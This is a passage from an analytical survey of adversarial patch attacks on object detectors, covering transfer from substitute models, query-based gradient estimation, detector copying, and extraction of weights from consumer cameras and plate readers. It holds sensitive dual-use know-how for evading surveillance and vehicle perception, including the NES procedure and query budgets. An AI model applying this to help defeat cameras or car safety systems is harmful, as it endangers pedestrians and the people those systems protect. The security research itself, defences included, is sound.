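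### Making a patch less specific to its substitute

Huang and colleagues compare training a patch to training a model. A model trained on too few examples overfits, meaning it fits their peculiarities and fails on new ones. A patch trained on one detector can likewise overfit to that detector. Training on more substitutes would help, but they are hard to find and take a lot of resources to use, so T-SEA uses three components to imitate variety with a single substitute.

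- **Varied images.** The attacker slightly crops, rotates and recolours the training pictures, within limits that keep them natural.
- **A varied model.** Many backbones consist of residual blocks, which add the output of a few layers, F(z), to their own input, z. A technique called ShakeDrop replaces z + F(z) with z + s · F(z). The factor s is 1 about half the time and otherwise a random number between 0 and 2. Each training step therefore uses a slightly different detector.
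- **Patch cutout.** In nine out of ten cases, the attacker covers a random square of the patch with grey during training, so that the attack cannot depend on one small area.

The group tested each component separately on YOLOv5, then measured transfer to seven other detectors. The figures are mAP for people in INRIA images, scored against each detector's own output on the clean images.

| Training method | YOLOv5 (white-box) | Mean of seven other detectors (black-box) |
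|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 13.39% | 48.25% |
| With varied images | 18.47% | 42.42% |
| With a varied model | 12.54% | 39.40% |
| With patch cutout | 6.80% | 32.54% |
| With all three | 1.37% | 19.59% |

Varying the images made the patch weaker on YOLOv5 and stronger on other detectors, as one would expect if the original patch had overfitted. The other two components improved both results, so a stronger patch than the original could have been made with the same access to YOLOv5.

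#### Several substitutes

Zhu and colleagues' attack, AdvAD, trains one patch on two very different detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, together. It adds up their losses using weights that change during training so that a detector with a large loss does not dominate. Changing the weights contributed little, since mAP under attack rose by less than half a point on every detector without it.

They trained the patch on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, so only the SSD result in their main comparison shows transfer to an unseen model. They also tried other pairs of substitutes, so each detector's score when it was in the pair can be compared with its score when it was not. These figures are mAP on COCO.

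| Target | Plain grey patch | Target in the training pair | Target not in the training pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 58.89% | 23.61% or 33.09% | 28.15% |
| Faster R-CNN | 46.95% | 28.30% or 29.27% | 33.87% |
| SSD | 56.89% | 21.00% or 29.03% | 32.08% |

Patches trained without the target model were between 3 and 11 points less effective against SSD than patches trained with it, and about 5 points less effective against Faster R-CNN. Against YOLOv5, the patch trained without it did better than one of the two trained with it.

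Results for competing methods are less stable. Zhu and colleagues found that the 2019 patch of Thys and colleagues, computed on YOLOv5, transferred to SSD better than T-SEA did, leaving SSD at 37.47%, compared with 40.06% for T-SEA. Huang and colleagues had found the opposite for the same pair of models, with SSD at 50.73% for the 2019 patch and 30.78% for T-SEA. The two groups used different test images, and Zhu and colleagues averaged over all classes, not only people.

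#### Location as well as confidence

Most patch attacks lower only the confidence of boxes. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also target their position in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, which introduces the attack P3A. For each image, they take the ten candidates with the highest product of objectness and person score. They multiply each product by the box's IoU with the largest person in the image, and then minimise the highest result:

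loss = max (objectness × person score × IoU)

Suppose one box has a combined score of 0.80 and an IoU of 0.9 with the person, and another has a score of 0.85 but an IoU of 0.4. An attack on confidence alone would start with the second box, but P3A starts with the first because 0.80 × 0.9 = 0.72 is larger than 0.85 × 0.4 = 0.34. The attack needs both parts of the loss. Minimising IoU alone shifted the boxes but did not lower their confidence, and the attack failed on every image.

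P3A also prepares the patch for cameras in cars. The usual training photographs are about 600 pixels wide, while images in the driving datasets are at least 1,200 pixels wide and the pedestrians in them are small. In half of the training steps, the attacker therefore adds a border that enlarges the image to 1,920 by 1,920 pixels, so that the person keeps the same number of pixels but takes up a smaller part of it.

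#### A stage without any detector

An attacker can do part of the work without a substitute model. In *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026) camouflage whole vehicles rather than just a patch. In the first stage, which they call a no-box attack, they train an image generator to recolour a vehicle like its surroundings or like something common in the scene, such as sky behind an aeroplane. This training preserves the vehicle's light and dark areas, and therefore its visible shape, and uses no detector's output or gradients.

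A second stage continues the training against a known detector, using its weights. Fang and colleagues report that the method lowers AP by more than 38% and also works on unseen detectors. The 38% figure does not show how much each stage contributes. Keeping a detector secret cannot prevent whatever the first stage achieves alone, because that stage uses software to produce ordinary camouflage.

### Lower mAP and missed pedestrians

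All the transfer results so far measure success by a fall in AP or mAP. Cao and colleagues argue that this measure overstates the danger to pedestrians. A patch can split the box around a person into several smaller ones. If none has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the whole person, the evaluation counts the person as missed and every fragment as a false alarm. A patch can also shrink the box. If a person is 180 pixels tall and the box covers only the top 80 at full width, the IoU is 0.44, which also counts as a miss. In both cases the car still receives a box where the pedestrian is, so Cao and colleagues expect it to slow down or stop.

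*Making an Invisibility Cloak* provides earlier evidence of such fragments. Its adversarial clothing lowered AP more than it raised the share of hidden wearers, because the detectors often returned several partial boxes for one person.

Cao and colleagues propose the practical attack success rate (PASR), which counts an image as a success if at least one person in it is hidden, meaning that no predicted box touches that person's box. The table compares the two measures for patches computed on YOLOv2 and tested on Faster R-CNN. The figures are averages over eight datasets that the attacker did not use in training. AdvTshirt is an older attack designed for clothing.

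| Patch | mAP | PASR |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 82.50% | 23.07% |
| 2019 patch of Thys and colleagues | 74.70% | 31.56% |
| AdvTshirt | 62.86% | 44.91% |
| T-SEA | 53.39% | 26.03% |
| P3A | 27.00% | 47.46% |

T-SEA lowers mAP by 29 points compared with a random patch but hides someone in only 3% more of the images. The 2019 patch lowers mAP much less than T-SEA but hides someone in more images. P3A does best on both measures, though its lead over AdvTshirt is 36 points in mAP and less than 3 points in PASR.

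PASR is more lenient in one respect, since missing one person in a crowd counts as a success. This helps explain why even random patches score 23%. But a box around a neighbour can touch a hidden person and turn a success into a failure. The experiments measured only what detectors returned, so the claim that a car would brake for a partial box is an assumption.

The group also ran a small physical test. A person stood still with a patch on A4 paper on their chest while a car carrying a phone camera approached at about 7 km/h. With P3A, YOLOv4-tiny failed to detect the person for 2.30 seconds straight, over roughly the last 4 metres. The longest gap in detection was 0.40 seconds with the 2019 patch and 0.30 seconds with T-SEA. With blank paper, the model detected the person with a confidence above 0.9.

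### What the gap between white-box and black-box results measures

Researchers often report one white-box figure and an average over several black-box targets. Comparing the two mixes the effect of the patch's source with differences between the targets, since some detectors are easier to fool whichever model the patch was trained on. A fairer comparison keeps the target fixed and changes the model used to train the patch. Huang and colleagues' T-SEA results allow this. All figures are mAP for people on INRIA.

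| Target | Grey patch | Patch from the target itself | Best of seven substitutes | Worst of seven substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 67.75% | 1.73% | 9.28% (Faster R-CNN) | 38.85% (YOLOv3-tiny) |
| YOLOv3 | 76.22% | 5.76% | 4.08% (Faster R-CNN) | 47.13% (YOLOv3-tiny) |
| YOLOv4 | 75.22% | 4.22% | 5.68% (YOLOv2) | 52.75% (YOLOv3-tiny) |
| YOLOv5 | 81.86% | 1.37% | 6.91% (YOLOv2) | 61.18% (YOLOv3-tiny) |
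| Faster R-CNN | 61.75% | 3.08% | 16.24% (YOLOv4) | 49.12% (YOLOv3-tiny) |
| SSD | 72.05% | 5.13% | 20.55% (YOLOv2) | 55.44% (YOLOv3-tiny) |

The attacker loses at most about 15 points compared with full access if he uses the best substitute, and between 37 and 60 if he uses the worst. Secrecy therefore hinders him little if he happens to choose well. He cannot check his choice without access to the target, but general findings can guide it. Bayer and colleagues computed ten patches on each of their 28 detectors and found that larger models usually gave more transferable patches than smaller ones of the same family. The poor results of YOLOv3-tiny fit this pattern. Large YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 models were the best sources, while patches from the transformer RT-DETR and from YOLO-NAS transferred badly.

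In one row of the table, a patch trained on a substitute model works better than one trained on the target itself, and Cao and colleagues report more such cases. With P3A on unfamiliar datasets, a patch from another model had a higher PASR than the target's own patch on six of eight detectors. On YOLOv4, the patch from SSD reached 43.55%, compared with 25.68% for YOLOv4's own patch. Bayer and colleagues likewise found that patches from almost every other model family worked better on YOLO-NAS than patches computed on YOLO-NAS.

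An attacker who has the target's weights can also compute patches on substitute models, test them all on his copy of the target, and keep the best. The best patch available to him is therefore at least as good as the best available to an attacker without the weights. When a patch trained on a substitute outperforms one trained on the target, the white-box optimisation must have failed to find the best patch, perhaps because it overfitted to the training images or the model's gradients were hard to use. The published gap compares two outputs of one algorithm, so it can understate the value of access to the weights.

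Changing the images can weaken a patch as much as changing the model. Huang and colleagues tested their YOLOv5 patch, trained on INRIA, on new pictures. On people from COCO, its white-box score rose from 1.37% to 37.28% (lower means a stronger attack), close to the black-box average of 38.87%. On security-camera footage, the white-box score was 38.71% and the black-box average was 19.91%, so the patch was weaker on the model it was trained on than on the other models on average. An attacker who knows only the detector may be no better off than one who knows only the scene.

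The gap applies only to an attacker who computes one patch and never sees the target's response. It doesn't measure what an attacker could do by querying the target and improving the patch, or by obtaining the weights later, so it doesn't show how long secrecy would protect the target.

### Attacks on commercial traffic-sign recognition

The experiments described so far used detectors that anyone can download. Manufacturers keep the models in commercial cars private, inside larger systems that researchers cannot inspect. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system. Without access to the car's model, the researchers altered speed-limit signs in ways meant to be hard for people to notice. They report that the signs consistently fooled the car in real driving.

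Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested how far such successes generalise in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* by trying attacks from academic papers on a range of commercial systems. Overall, the attacks succeeded much less often than the original papers would suggest. One had already worked on a commercial system in its original paper, but that success did not carry over to the other systems, so success on one system is weak evidence that an attack will work on another.

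The tests also showed that many commercial systems have a feature that academic experiments had left out, which Wang and colleagues call spatial memorization. Once the system has recognised a sign at a certain place, it keeps the sign in memory even if the detector misses it in later frames. A hiding attack therefore has to work in every frame, whereas an attack that makes a false sign appear has to work only once.

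Suppose a car's detector checks a sign five times independently, and each attack has a 50% chance of working on each check. The hiding attack fools the system only if it works all five times, a chance of 0.5<sup>5</sup>, or about 3%. The false-sign attack fools the system if it works at least once, a chance of about 97%. The two chances differ by nearly 94 percentage points, although a frame-by-frame evaluation would score both attacks at 50%. Wang and colleagues report that this difference can reach 93.8 points or more, and that measurements on the model alone can misjudge an attack's effect on the whole system by about 50 points.

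A patch that works in one frame will often work in the next, so real frames are not independent. But a car approaches a sign from far away, and printed patches tend to lose their effect with distance, as they did in the tests by D'Urso and colleagues. A system with memory could recognise the sign while it is still far away and retain that detection, even if the patch worked perfectly at close range.

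It is therefore unclear how much of the shortfall came from secrecy. Attacks on one commercial system failed to carry over to another, as would be expected if patches transfer poorly between unknown models. However, memory would obstruct a hiding attack even if the manufacturer published the weights, and Wang and colleagues name it only as one potential major factor. A manufacturer could separate the effects of secrecy and memory by testing the same transferred patches with the memory on and off, then repeating both tests with patches computed from its own weights.

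## Patches and model copies made from queries

An attacker who trains a patch on a substitute model learns only at the end whether it works on the target detector. If the attacker can send images to the target and see its outputs, they can use those outputs to improve the patch step by step or to train a copy of the detector, without needing its weights. How well either method works depends on what each output contains and how many outputs the attacker can get.

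### Estimating a gradient from random probes

In place of backpropagation, an attacker who sees the scores can change the patch a little and check whether the person score falls. Testing one colour value at a time would take hundreds of thousands of queries for a single step. Natural evolution strategies (NES), which Ilyas and colleagues applied to image classifiers in 2018, change all the values at once, at random, and estimate the gradient from many such probes:

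g ≈ (1 / (M · σ)) · Σ r<sub>i</sub> · ε<sub>i</sub>

M is the number of probes, ε<sub>i</sub> is a pattern of random noise with one number for each colour value, and σ sets the strength of the noise. The result r<sub>i</sub> is how far the person score fell with noise pattern i. In each step, the attacker

1. makes M copies of the current patch and adds a different noise pattern to each, scaled by σ;
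2. pastes each copy into the image, queries the detector and records how far the score fell, counting a rise as negative;
3. multiplies each noise pattern by its result and adds up the products;
4. divides the sum by M · σ, which gives g, the estimated direction in which the score falls fastest;
5. moves the patch a little in that direction and starts again.

Suppose one probe brightens a certain pixel (+1) and the score falls by 0.02, while another darkens it (−1) and the score rises by 0.01. Multiplying each pixel change by the fall in score, with a rise counted as a negative fall, gives 0.02 and 0.01. Both results are positive, which suggests that brightening the pixel lowers the score.

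Each probe changes every pixel at once, so the effects of the other pixels obscure the contribution of any single one. For the toy detector with 128 pixels, 50 probes give the right direction for about 73% of the pixels, and 500 probes for about 98%. For a patch with 270,000 equally important colour values, 50 probes give the right direction for only about 50.5% of the values.

*Patch of Invisibility* shows the same problem on real detectors. Its attack avoids the problem by using NES to optimize 120 numbers that an image generator turns into a picture. The table gives the average precision (AP) for people on the INRIA dataset. All three query-based methods had a budget of 110,000 queries.

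| Detector | No patch | Random search over pixels | NES over pixels | NES through the generator | 2019 white-box patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-YOLOv3 | 100% | 79.6% | 77.7% | 23.2% | 8.4% |
| Tiny-YOLOv4 | 93.0% | 79.6% | 77.9% | 16.3% | 11.3% |
| YOLOv5s | 94.0% | 73.6% | 71.8% | 28.6% | 25.6% |
| SSD | 72.4% | 67.4% | 67.2% | 37.2% | 43.7% |
| DETR | 95.4% | 88.7% | 87.7% | 57.3% | 85.9% |

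NES beat random search by less than two points when it optimized pixels. When it worked through the generator, it came close to the white-box patch or beat it on three detectors. These results are the best of eight runs per detector, so they somewhat overstate the method's performance. On both YOLOv5s and SSD, the paper's results show that the method beat only one of the two white-box attacks in the comparison, although the paper claims it beat both.

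### PatchBandit

PatchBandit, the June 2026 attack in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, also uses the detector's predicted boxes, classes and scores. It makes a separate patch for each image and tries to suppress the class the detector reports with the highest confidence. Earlier attacks searched for a good pattern, or for a pattern and position together, but PatchBandit also searches for the smallest size that works.

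To choose a position, the attack divides the image into a grid and describes each cell by a few features, such as closeness to an object's box, texture and whether the cell touches the border. A simple linear model predicts from these features how much a patch in that cell would lower the confidence. Because the model's coefficients are uncertain, the attack draws a plausible set of them at random in each round, picks the cell with the largest predicted drop under that set, and updates the model with the result. This method, called Thompson sampling, tries many cells at first and settles on good ones as evidence accumulates.

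In the chosen cell, the attack improves the texture with NES. It starts with a small patch and enlarges it only after several rounds without progress.

A patch succeeds only if confidence in the original class falls by at least 0.25, to 0.10 or less, on the plain image. This "suppression" is a looser standard than hiding the object, because the detector may still return a box with another class. In one example, a patch changed the detection from a boat with a confidence of 0.91 to a cat with a confidence of 0.92.

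| Detector | Suppressed | Median patch area, share of image | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 77.5% | 8.32% | 1,079 |
| Faster R-CNN | 89.7% | 0.92% | 177 |
| YOLOS, a transformer | 59.1% | 8.32% | 290 |

The query counts are uncertain because the paper elsewhere gives medians of 49 for YOLOv5 and 8 for Faster R-CNN, both about 22 times smaller than the figures in the table. These may be counts of search rounds, each with some 22 queries, but the paper does not explain the difference. It also lists a confidence drop of 0.075 for Faster R-CNN, which cannot be typical if nine in ten images met the required drop of at least 0.25.

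In one variant of the attack, enlarging the patch sooner halved the queries on YOLOv5 to 529 and left the success rate unchanged. A fixed patch covering 14.79% of the image needed only 133 queries but had a lower success rate, 71.1%. Without the features that guide placement, the attack suppressed slightly more objects on YOLOv5 (78.9%). On Faster R-CNN, it suppressed about the same number but needed twice as many queries. These two results only weakly support the paper's conclusion that placement plays a key role.

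The researchers compare their 49 queries with the 110,000 of *Patch of Invisibility* and claim a reduction of over three orders of magnitude. With 1,079 queries, the reduction is only two orders. *Patch of Invisibility* also makes one patch for use on many people, whereas PatchBandit makes a patch for a single photograph. At 1,079 queries each, PatchBandit would reach 110,000 queries after about 100 photographs.

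The two papers also used different detectors and different measures of success. Nguyen and colleagues warn against ranking attacks by published results because of such differences and because query limits vary. PatchBandit's tests had no random or grey patch as a control. The results support the narrower claim that an attacker who sees scores can often suppress an object in one image with hundreds of queries, or about a thousand.

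The physical evidence is four views of bottles with a printed patch, seen from 40 to 54 cm away. YOLOv5 labelled the original bottle a chair and, from another angle, a TV monitor. It still recognised two other bottles, with confidences of 0.41 and 0.81, but misplaced their bounding boxes.

### Scores, boxes and alarms

NES works only if small changes to the patch produce changes in the detector's output that the attacker can see. Suppose a patch lowers the detector's confidence for a person from 0.89 to 0.81, and the detection threshold is 0.25. An attacker who sees the score knows the patch is improving. An attacker who sees only boxes and labels may notice that the box has moved slightly, while one who hears only an alarm notices no change, because it sounds in both cases.

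*An adversarial attack on DNN-based black-box object detectors* (2020) presents the Evaporate Attack, which needs only the positions and labels of boxes. The paper reports fooling rates of 84% on YOLOv3 and 48% on Faster R-CNN, counting an attack as successful only if every object disappeared. *A Large-scale Multiple-objective Method for Black-box Attack against Object Detection* (2022) calls a later attack, PRFA, the first to fool detectors through queries, but Evaporate had already done so.

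Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Out-of-the-box*, use boxes and labels to find which parts of an image a detection depends on. They cover parts of the image until they have a minimal set of pixels that still produces the detection, then disturb those pixels. In 62% of cases, some of the pixels lay outside the object's box. A single disturbance outside the box made YOLO lose the object in 3.3% of cases, compared with 7.8% inside it. On RT-DETR both rates were 0.1% or less. The full method searches further and does better, but like Evaporate, it alters the image file rather than making a printable patch.

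When the model returns only its decision, the attacker has to measure something other than the score. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (2018) explains that the usual gradient estimates fail because a small change to the input almost never flips the decision. It replaces the score with the distance the input must move in a given direction before the decision flips, which varies smoothly. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) also minimises the distance to the point where the decision flips. Both papers attack classifiers with faint noise.

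The same idea applies to a patch and an alarm. The attacker starts with a patch that already silences the alarm, perhaps one from a substitute model, and fades it towards plain grey. If the alarm is silent at full strength and sounds at half strength, he tries three quarters, then keeps halving the interval. Ten queries locate the strength at which the alarm starts to sound to within a thousandth of the full range. He then changes the pattern and checks whether it still works at a lower strength. This lets him measure his progress by degrees, but each measurement takes ten queries, and he needs a working patch before he can begin.

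### What 10,000 queries cost

An attacker who uses 50 probes per step for 200 steps needs 10,000 queries. If the patch must work in more than one picture, the attacker has to average each probe over several images, and using ten images raises the total to 100,000. *Patch of Invisibility* gives a total of 110,000 queries, from 110 candidates in each of 1,000 rounds. Its published algorithm also averages each candidate over training photographs, so the detector must have processed more than 110,000 images.

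The effort depends mainly on how the attacker accesses the detector. An online service that handles ten images per second can process 10,000 queries in 17 minutes. An attacker who owns the same model of camera as the target can show it patches on a screen and, at one per second, make 10,000 queries in less than three hours.

The attacker's measurements will be noisy because the camera's scores vary between frames. If they typically vary by 0.05 and a probe changes the score by 0.01, he has to average about 25 frames to reduce the noise to the size of the effect. This takes less than a second at 30 frames per second. He then prints one patch and takes it to the site, and the target's owner has seen none of the queries. The attack works only if his camera runs the same version of the detector as the target and shows him scores, not only alarms.

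An attacker who can only walk past someone else's camera is far worse off than one who can query his own. With one probe per visit and ten visits a day, 10,000 probes take 1,000 days. The light and his posture change between visits, so he cannot repeat a measurement under the same conditions. He usually sees no score and may not learn whether an alarm went off. In practice, he can test a few finished patches at most. If the camera is mass-produced, however, he can buy another one and query that, so keeping the weights secret gives less protection than the difficulty of querying the installed unit suggests.

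### Copying a detector through its answers

An attacker can also use the target's outputs to train a copy of it, rather than to improve a single patch. He sends ordinary photographs to the target, records the boxes and labels it returns, and trains a new detector to reproduce them. Because he has the copy's weights, he can compute patches on it by backpropagation without querying the target again. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) distinguishes attacks that start with the target's training data or a similar dataset from those that have to synthesise their query images.

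Detectors are harder to copy than classifiers. *MEAOD* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2023) explains that the target returns only the boxes that survive non-maximum suppression, and its mistakes become wrong labels in the copy's training data. An image without familiar objects often produces no boxes. The attack therefore takes 6,000 of its 10,000 query images from the attacker's own collection, preferring those on which the unfinished copy is most uncertain. It finds the other 4,000 through internet searches for classes that are still rare in the training data.

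In *SODM*, Zhang, An and colleagues (2023) need no such photographs because they generate pictures of the target's classes with Stable Diffusion. They then add versions of these pictures with erased areas or adversarial noise. The table gives mAP at an IoU of 0.5, and the figures for the two older methods are Zhang and colleagues' own measurements.

| Method | Detector copied | Queries | Original's mAP | Copy's mAP | Share |
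|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEAOD | YOLOv3, everyday scenes | 10,000 | 65.3% | 42.4% | 65% |
| MEAOD | YOLOv5, everyday scenes | 10,000 | 64.1% | 45.7% | 71% |
| MEAOD | Fast R-CNN, driving scenes | 10,000 | 61.5% | 52.3% | 85% |
| SODM | RetinaNet, everyday scenes | 8,993 | 76.9% | 71.6% | 93% |
| Imitated Detectors | RetinaNet, everyday scenes | 12,000 | 76.9% | 61.2% | 80% |
| Knockoff | RetinaNet, everyday scenes | 35,780 | 76.9% | 20.7% | 27% |

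In the MEAOD tests, good query images mattered more than knowing the architecture, which helped little. Even randomly chosen images gave 62% for YOLOv5 on everyday scenes, compared with 71% for the full method. With up to 25,000 queries, the share levelled off at about 86%. Training a copy took about 28 hours on two graphics cards, while the originals took 80 to 127 hours.

SODM's count of 8,993 queries understates how many an attacker would make by following the published procedure. The attacker queries the target with all three groups of pictures before choosing the best combination for training, but the count includes only the queries for the chosen combination.

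These accuracy figures measure how well the copy finds real objects, not whether it makes the same mistakes as the original. They therefore also provide little evidence about whether patches made on the copy would fool the original. Li and colleagues took their query images from labeled public datasets but did not compare the copy with a detector trained on those labels without queries, so it is unclear how much the target's outputs helped. Neither they nor Zhang and colleagues computed patches on their copies.

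In *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores*, Na, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained "shadow" models on the outputs of detectors that recognise 21 kinds of snack, then used patches made with those models to attack the original detectors. They report that this can raise success rates without access to the detectors' weights, though such attacks remain more limited than attacks with that access.

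For comparison, patches computed on YOLOv5 itself hid about 91% of the snacks from it in digital tests, while patches from an ordinary Faster R-CNN hid about 50% and random noise hid 34%. The attacker had considerable help, because the shadow models were trained on the same snack dataset as the originals and belonged to the same model families. The attack's success therefore does not show that a copy made from outside photographs would work as well.

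### Limiting answers and queries

Hiding the confidence scores stops attacks such as PatchBandit in their published form, and users who need only the boxes lose little. The boxes still reveal which parts of an image the detector responds to, and an attacker can still use them as labels to train a copy. Rounding the scores is a weaker defense because, if the service reports two decimals, the attacker can use stronger noise so that each probe moves the score by more than 0.01.

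Li and colleagues suggest randomly lowering some high scores. An attacker who discards low-scoring boxes would then lose correct labels, but so would honest users who apply a threshold. Returning only a decision reveals even less, but *PredCoin* (2021) cites an attack on classifiers that uses only labels and at most 5,000 queries. The paper proposes a defence against such attacks and notes that some defences designed for white-box attacks do not stop them.

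A limit on queries slows both methods. At 500 queries per account per day, 10,000 queries take 20 days with one account or two days with ten. But even a strict limit leaves the attacker enough queries to test patches he has prepared elsewhere. If he has seven patches from seven substitute models, he can try each on ten photographs and keep the best, using only 70 queries. Because patches from different substitutes vary so much in strength, those 70 queries could help him more than thousands of random probes.

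An operator can also look for attack queries. *Blacklight* (2020), a defence against query-based attacks, relies on even efficient attacks sending thousands of queries, nearly all slight variations of one image. PatchBandit's queries fit this description, since everything outside the patch stays the same. An attack that copies the model can send each photograph only once, so its queries can look like a normal customer's. On a fixed surveillance camera, the check would raise constant false alarms, because consecutive frames of an empty corridor are nearly identical even when there is no attack.

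All of these measures require the operator to control the interface and see the queries. If the detector runs inside a camera that the attacker has bought, he can query it as often as he likes, and he may be able to read the weights from the device without any queries.

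## How detector weights become known

An attacker can find a detector's weights in a camera they have bought, in the public collections that many products' models come from, or at the company that trained the detector.

### Public models and their fine-tuned copies

Companies often build a detector by downloading a public model, such as a YOLO trained on COCO, and fine-tuning it, which means continuing the training on their own images. If the product needs other classes, they replace the final layer with one that starts from random weights, while the other layers start from the public weights. Some developers freeze the early layers during fine-tuning, so the weights in those layers stay identical to the public ones.

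A company that uses a public model unchanged has no secret weights. If it fine-tunes the model on private images, only those images, the new final layer and the changes to the other layers are secret. An attacker then cannot compute exact gradients for the company's product, but still has the public model it was built from.

In the toy example, using a substitute model that gave the right direction for 60% of the pixels raised the number of pixels needed to hide the person from 128 to 640. If fine-tuning leaves the right direction unchanged for 90% of the pixels, a patch computed on the public model needs 128 / (2 × 0.90 − 1) = 160 pixels, only a quarter more than with the product's own weights. The 90% is an assumption, and the real share depends on how long the company trained the model, which images it used, and how many layers it froze.

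Experiments with detectors retrained from scratch offer indirect evidence of whether patches computed on a public base model also work on fine-tuned versions of it. In *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, retraining gave YOLOv3 some protection and YOLOv2 none. Patches should transfer at least as well to a fine-tuned model because, unlike those retrained copies, it starts from the base's weights, though different training images could cancel this advantage. A company can test patches computed on the public base against its own fine-tuned detector, and compare the results with those for plain grey patches and patches computed from the detector's own weights.

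The public base model is less useful to an attacker if it can't detect the class of object that the product detects. The COCO dataset labels people and cars but not licence plates, so a model trained on it has no plate score for a patch to lower. The attacker can get around this by fine-tuning the same base on his own photographs of plates, which gives him a model that shares the target's base but was fine-tuned on different pictures.

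### A licence-plate reader with published weights

Kalidasu and Ganapathy (April 2026), in *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*, attacked fast-alpr, an open-source plate reader whose weights anyone can download. Their attack, SPAR, is a printed border that surrounds the plate without covering it. They wanted to know what an attacker with little money and limited technical knowledge could do with the weights. AI coding assistants wrote all the code, the training set was 240 photographs of one car, and the attack cost less than $100, about half of it for printing. They argue that the border is legal in Texas.

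The software works in two stages. A small YOLOv9 detector finds the plate, and a second model reads the characters inside the box. SPAR attacks both. Its loss for the detector is, in essence,

loss = − IoU / confidence

where the IoU is between the predicted box and the outer edge of the border. Seen straight on, the border is 1.6 times as wide and as high as the plate, so a box that fits the plate exactly has an IoU of 0.39. With a confidence of 0.9, the loss is −0.43. If the box grows until the IoU is 0.8 and the confidence drops to 0.6, the loss falls to −1.33. The larger box also feeds the printed border to the second model, which can mistake parts of it for characters.

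Kalidasu and Ganapathy made one border to disrupt reading and another to make the software output a chosen plate number that differed from the real one in two characters. The first column of numbers below is relative to the number of correct reads without a border.

| Test | Disruption: fall in correct reads | Impersonation: chosen number returned |
|---|---|---|
| Digital | 72.5% | 15.9% |
| Physical, all conditions | 49.2% | 13.8% |
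| Physical, best light for each border | 60.0% (full sun) | 17.8% (dusk) |

Some of the physical results involve transfer between closely related detectors. For the phone photographs, taken from about 1.5 to 15 metres away, the researchers switched from the small detector they had trained on to a larger YOLOv9 detector from the same project, because the small one often missed the plate even without a border. On average, the disruption border lowered the small detector's confidence by 20.5% and the larger one's by 14.2%.

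The control plate had no border, so the results do not show how much of the effect came from the specific pattern and how much from surrounding the plate with something busy. Limited evidence comes from a digital test in which removing the penalty for abrupt colour changes resulted in 98.7% more correct reads than under the full attack. That is about 55 rather than 28 for every 100 correct reads without a border. The details of the pattern clearly matter, but even the weaker border prevented almost half of the reads.

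At night with a camera flash, the disruption border backfired, raising correct reads by 35%. Kalidasu and Ganapathy suspect the border helped the detector locate the plate, whose reflective surface was then easy to read. They do not claim that the border would work on other cars, plates or plate readers, and they chose not to test it on commercial systems to avoid enabling harm.

### Weights on a camera the attacker can buy

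A product that runs its detector on the device must store the weights there. In *AI'll Be Watching You*, Tracey, Schulz and colleagues (2024) at the security company HiddenLayer examined Wyze home security cameras. They found the person-detection model in a software library on the camera. It takes colour images of 448 by 256 pixels and recognises people, vehicles, pets, packages and faces. The file was in a proprietary format from the chip supplier Ingenic, but the group wrote a program that could read its layers.

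The file did not immediately give the group white-box access. Their first program for running the model returned unreliable bounding boxes, and they could not emulate the camera's AI chip on an ordinary computer. They instead ran the detector on the camera with images they chose. This gave them the confidence scores, which the detector normally does not pass on to the rest of the camera's software. They also learned that the camera alerts its owner to a person only if the confidence exceeds 0.5. They covered parts of a picture and found that a face alone did not trigger a detection.

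They used the scores to look for ordinary photographs that would disturb the detector, rather than computing patches from gradients. They printed the most promising ones and held them up in front of a person. As a control, they digitally blanked out the printed picture and ran the detector on the same image again.

| Printed picture | Person confidence | Other detection | Person confidence, picture blanked out |
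|---|---|---|---|
| Car | no detection | vehicle, 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Dog | 0.45 | pet, 0.74 | 0.81 |

In both cases the camera would not have reported a person, and the control suggests that the picture, rather than the covering, was responsible. But each result comes from a single photograph. The effect varied with distance and angle, and small changes in position could undo it, so Tracey and colleagues considered the pictures too unreliable for a real attack. They did not make an optimised patch, so their results provide little evidence of how well one would work.

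With full control of the camera, the group could also change its confidence thresholds and make it label people as packages. An intruder with this much control of the target camera doesn't need a patch, but patches are useful to someone who studies his own camera and then walks past another of the same model.

An earlier case did include optimisation. In *Adversarial Machine Learning against Tesla's Autopilot*, Schneier quotes a summary by Keen Security Lab, which had full control of a Tesla Autopilot computer. The lab used an optimisation algorithm to create physical examples that fooled the automatic wipers and lane recognition. Neither function is object detection, but the lab had gone from a captured device to a physical attack on its vision system.

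### noRecognition

Bill Swearingen, a security professional from Kansas City, presented the project noRecognition at the security conferences Black Hat and Def Con in August 2026. It generates printed patterns meant to hide people and vehicles from detectors. The Italian news site Assodigitale reports the project's claim of 31.7 million trials on eleven targets. *DarkCogswell* (2026), on the amateur-radio site hamradio.my, lists the targets as five person detectors, four face detectors and two face-recognition models.

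Most of the eleven detectors are public designs, such as YOLOv8 and RetinaFace. One of the person detectors, a version of YOLOv5, reportedly comes from a deployed camera. In *The Camouflage Hoodie*, the blogger rawveg (2026) writes that Swearingen took apart a model file shipped on cameras made by Flock Safety, whose plate readers are used in thousands of American communities. The file's name includes "yoloV5", so anyone who saw it would know which public family to use as a substitute. *Anti-Surveillance Tech Is Coming as the Demand for Anti-AI Detection Increases* puts the number of Flock cameras at nearly 100,000. If many of them run the same file, anyone who obtains the weights from one of those cameras has the weights for all of them.

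#### Digital scores

The project's best result on the extracted detector is 148 non-detections in 240 trials (61.7%), compared with a reported 90% on the ordinary YOLOv5. According to hamradio.my, the 61.7% is for patterns that cover the whole garment, tested on people whose images were not used to optimise the patterns. Assodigitale notes that the scores are digital, with simulated printing and filming and full access to the models' weights. They therefore correspond to the on-screen white-box results in academic papers and do not measure how a printed shirt performs in the street.

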